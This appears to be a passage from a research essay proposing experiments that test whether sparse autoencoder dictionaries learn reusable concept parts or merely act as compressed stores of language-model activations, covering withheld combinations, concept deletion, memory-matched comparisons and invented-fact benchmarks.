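Barin-Pacela and colleagues leave constructing withheld combinations in natural text to future work. Articles on 20 subjects, each available in ten languages, would provide 200 combinations of subject and language. A researcher could withhold 40 of these, spread evenly across subjects and languages, from both the store and the dictionary's training data. Each subject would still appear in eight languages, and each language would still cover 16 subjects. The studied model's own training data would have included such combinations, so its activations on them should be normal. The dictionary and the store would each have to identify both the subject and the language of an activation from a withheld combination.

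If the store has no French passage about Byzantium, the nearest item to such a passage can match its subject or its language, but not both. A dictionary that had stored combinations would fail in the same way. A dictionary with separate atoms for subject and language should succeed, but so should a searcher who can subtract one average from another. The test should allow retrieval of that strength, but it should not let the searcher write new text, since that could supply the missing combination.

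Two attributes are therefore probably too few to distinguish a good dictionary from linear algebra. The researcher could add tone, format and historical period. Near-pure examples of any one concept get rarer as more concepts are active, so if fitting all the examples together is an advantage, the dictionary's lead should grow with each added attribute.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a measure that would suit this test. They chose the single atom with the best AUROC on familiar combinations, then measured its AUROC on the withheld ones. A classifier can combine evidence from many atoms, but this measure shows whether one atom responds to the concept regardless of what accompanies it. A searcher's direction can be scored in the same way. The researcher should use passages without names such as "Constantinople", which look similar in many languages and could reveal the subject. For the causal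 check, removing the French direction should make the model less likely to continue in French without changing the subject.

### Deleting a concept's neighbours

One test removes a concept from both the store and the dictionary's training data. For example, a researcher deletes every passage about Byzantium, along with any entries close to those passages, and trains the dictionary on the rest. The researcher then uses each method to describe activations from the deleted passages. Repeating the test while also deleting entries farther from those passages shows how accuracy changes with distance to the nearest remaining entry.

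Plain retrieval should get worse as the gap grows, returning passages about Rome or the Ottomans. A dictionary of general parts should decline more slowly, because it can still use atoms such as "empire", "medieval" and "Greek". If the dictionary is a compressed copy of its examples, it should decline as fast as the store does. The searcher is allowed to use linear algebra, which could also find the parts, but not to write new text about Byzantium.

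Incomplete deletion could spoil the result. If a filter removes 99% of a store's 300 entries about Byzantium, the average of the remaining three would still have a cosine of about 0.87 with the concept's direction, assuming their noise is independent. The researcher should therefore filter by direction as well as by words, estimating the direction as the difference between average activations on labelled passages with and without the concept.

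The interpreter can also use its own knowledge to guess "Byzantium" from "medieval", "Greek" and "empire". Scoring the recovered direction itself avoids this problem. For example, we can measure how well the direction separates new passages about Byzantium from passages about Rome. Adding the direction to the activations should also make the model write about Byzantium rather than Rome.

Two image studies have run this test on dictionaries, though not on stores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, left photographs of tench, a fish, out of an SAE's training data. A combination of the SAE's atoms still identified tench with an F1 of 0.80. *PEAK* (2026) describes an SAE for an image generator, trained without any prompts about the video-game character Mario. Comparing the SAE's coefficients on prompts with and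 without Mario still revealed atoms that could guide the character's removal.

Both results depend on labelled examples of the missing concept, and anyone with those examples could calculate a difference of averages. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a set of atoms can separate a concept from everything else in the data and still respond to large regions that contain no data. Such atoms might respond to anything unfamiliar, so the test should include other deleted concepts as negatives.

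### A concept seen only in company

This test gives a concept only one partner, whereas the withheld-combinations test gives every concept several. The corpus contains texts about Byzantium only in French, along with French texts on other subjects. The test then presents English texts about Byzantium and measures how often each method reports Byzantium without also reporting French.

Training could do worse than retrieval on this test. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for Byzantium and French, so that every training activation is either f₁ + f₂ or f₂. As in the earlier three-concept example, the sparsity penalty favours a merged atom along f₁ + f₂, here alongside one for f₂, over separate atoms for the two concepts. But the best reconstruction of f₁ alone is then

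0.71 × (f₁ + f₂)/√2 = 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂

and the dictionary reports as much French as Byzantium. A searcher who can subtract the average French activation avoids this mistake.

In real text the strengths of the concepts vary, which may give training enough near-pure cases to find f₁. Finding it would be good evidence that the dictionary abstracts. In artificial data, however, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between concepts, SAEs explained more variance but identified the concepts slightly less well. They attribute this to atoms that mix correlated concepts.

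The researcher also needs a control in which French never appears without Byzantium and the two always have the same relative strength. Nothing in the activations could then separate the two concepts, so any apparent success would have to come from the interpreter's own knowledge. For the causal check, adding the recovered direction while the model writes in English should make it mention Byzantium without switching to French.

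### Old and new activations

People classify training items better than equally typical new ones. A similar comparison can show how much a dictionary retains about particular activations. A researcher splits the corpus into two halves by document and builds a store and a dictionary from each half. Each activation is then old to one pair and new to the other, so differences in difficulty between activations cancel out. The researcher uses only activations whose nearest stored activation from another document is about equally close in both halves, then compares reconstruction error and description accuracy when the activations are old and when they are new.

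In this test, the store can return only the nearest item, which is the weakest form of retrieval. It has a perfect match for each activation already stored and a worse match for each new one. A dictionary of general parts should do about equally well on the activations it was trained on and on new ones, whereas a dictionary that stores examples should do better on those it was trained on.

Even a summary gives old items a small advantage. Suppose an atom points along the average of n activations of the form f + eᵢ, where f and the independent noise eᵢ both have length 1. The average's inner product with a new activation of this kind is about 1. With one of the original n, it is about

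1 + 1/n

because the average includes a small share of that activation's own noise. The average of two examples responds 50% more strongly to them than to new ones, while the average of 2,500 responds only 0.04% more strongly. The size of the gap therefore gives a rough estimate of how many examples an atom pools.

The researcher has to remove duplicate web pages first, because they could put the same text in both halves and hide the gap. A large gap would show that the dictionary retains instances, but not that it uses them to describe new activations. Smith and Minda raised this objection about people. The absence of a gap would not prove that the atoms are parts, because the averages of large clusters would also show no gap. The causal check tests whether an atom's direction changes the model's output equally on old and new texts.

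### Accuracy at equal memory

An activation of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and Balasubramanian and Feizi store each number in two bytes. At the same precision, HARP's store and the dictionary it competed with in concept discovery need

store: 26,000,000 × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 186 GB

dictionary: 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.9 GB

The dictionary's size calculation includes a factor of 2 because each atom also has a row in the encoder. The store is about 99 times as large, not counting text. Storing each document once would add only about 0.1 GB, but storing a separate 128-character window for every entry would add 3.3 GB, more than the size of the whole dictionary.

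Shrinking the store to the dictionary's 1.9 GB is a better way to equalize memory than enlarging the dictionary to the store's 186 GB. The enlarged dictionary would have 13 million atoms, or one for every two stored activations, and could memorize much of the store. A 1.9 GB store could hold 262,144 vectors, either randomly chosen activations or cluster averages. It could also hold all 26 million activations, compressed to at most 72 bytes each.

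Product quantization is a standard way to compress stored activations. It splits each activation into, for example, 64 blocks of 56 numbers and replaces each block with the closest of 256 patterns learned for that position. One byte can identify a pattern, so each activation takes 64 bytes.

A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has about 260 entries in the full store, but only two or three in the random sample. The compressed store keeps all of them, but stores each one less accurately.

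The same-corpus rule changes the sizes to compare, because Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that 26 million activations are enough for a dictionary of about 16,000 atoms but not for one of 131,072. A dictionary with 16,384 atoms takes 0.23 GB, the same as 32,768 activations, so the full store of 26 million is about 800 times as large. Compressing the full store to the dictionary's size would leave only nine bytes for each activation.

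An SAE and a compressed store can be compared by their accuracy on the withheld-combination and deletion tests at several sizes, with linear algebra allowed. If the SAE is a lossy database, the store should match it at every size. If the SAE has found reusable parts, it should be clearly more accurate at small sizes, where the store holds too few examples. The recovered directions should also pass the causal check at each size.

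Product quantization is a demanding comparison because it rebuilds each activation from learned patterns, which makes it a kind of dictionary too. But its patterns cover arbitrary blocks of numbers, and nothing in the method ties them to concepts. If it scored as well as the SAE, the SAE's score would not be evidence that the SAE's atoms are concepts. The interpreter's weights take up far more memory than either method and already contain knowledge of most concepts. Having the interpreter guess without any evidence would show how much of the score comes from that knowledge.

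In a partial result, Rumbelow's largest set of founders detected concepts about as well as an SAE with a similar number of atoms. It used little more than half the memory, because a founder needs one list of numbers and an atom needs two. But the test used labelled texts to choose the best founder or atom, which makes the task easier than describing an unknown activation.

### Facts that no stored text contains

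A fine-tuned model can hold facts that appear in none of the texts in a store, such as those in PersonaQA's invented biographies. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) made three versions of PersonaQA in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The first gives people attributes that fit common associations with their names, the second shuffles those attributes, and the third invents new ones. A decoder trained on LatentQA named the right country for 72% of the people in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third. A language model that saw only the question scored 36%, 2% and 0%.

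The shuffled version would suit a comparison with retrieval. The store and the dictionary would both come from the fine-tuned model's activations on ordinary text that never mentions the invented people. Each method would have to identify an attribute, such as a favourite food, from the activation on a person's name. If the activation represents the food, its neighbours in the store could include passages about that food, which is how HARP found secret words. The searcher may use linear algebra but may not run the fine-tuned model, because it could then simply ask the model for the answer.

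In the third version, the food's name does not appear in any ordinary text, so neither a retrieved passage nor an atom's label could supply it. A decoder that began as a copy of the fine-tuned model could still name the food, but the answer might come from the decoder's own weights rather than from the activation.

Li and colleagues trained a decoder on the invented facts and gave it activations from a model that had never learned them. The decoder still named the person's favourite food 45% of the time, with at most ten foods to choose from. Every decoder in this test should therefore also be run on activations from a model that never learned the facts, where it should do no better than guessing. The researcher should also confirm that the fine-tuned model's activation contains the fact, for instance with a linear probe. Replacing the recovered direction for one food with the direction for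 another should then change that model's answer about the person.

AObench, the set of oracle tests from Bauer and colleagues, has a related task that needs no invented facts. The oracle predicts which answer a model would give to a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning and made it answer. Researchers can check the prediction by interrupting the model. Text inversion is still a risk because the oracle could reconstruct the question and solve it. The most useful cases are therefore those where the model would answer wrongly.

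### Results that would decide between them

A dictionary would show that retrieval is not enough if it clearly beat linear algebra in tests with withheld combinations, deleted concepts or equal memory, and its directions also passed the causal check. Beating the nearest item would be weak evidence, since HARP already subtracts and averages. For decoders, the decisive result would be to succeed on the shuffled facts where retrieval fails, but score no better than guessing when the activations come from a model that never learned those facts.

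The claim that a dictionary has learned reusable parts would fail if the dictionary both lost accuracy as quickly as the store when a concept's neighbours were removed and could not recognize familiar concepts in new combinations. Failing only one of these tests could have a narrower cause, such as a weak encoder or a merged atom. Replacing the encoder with sparse coding would help distinguish these. If a compressed store also matched the dictionary at every size, the description of SAEs as lossy databases would fit well.

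Several outcomes would not favor either position. Both methods might identify two-attribute combinations, or both might fail when two concepts always occur together. If the dictionary were as accurate as a store 100 times its size, that would show that it compresses well, but a compressed set of examples might do the same. If the store matched the dictionary only when the language model searching it could write new text, the interpretation would depend on how much of the abstraction came from that model.
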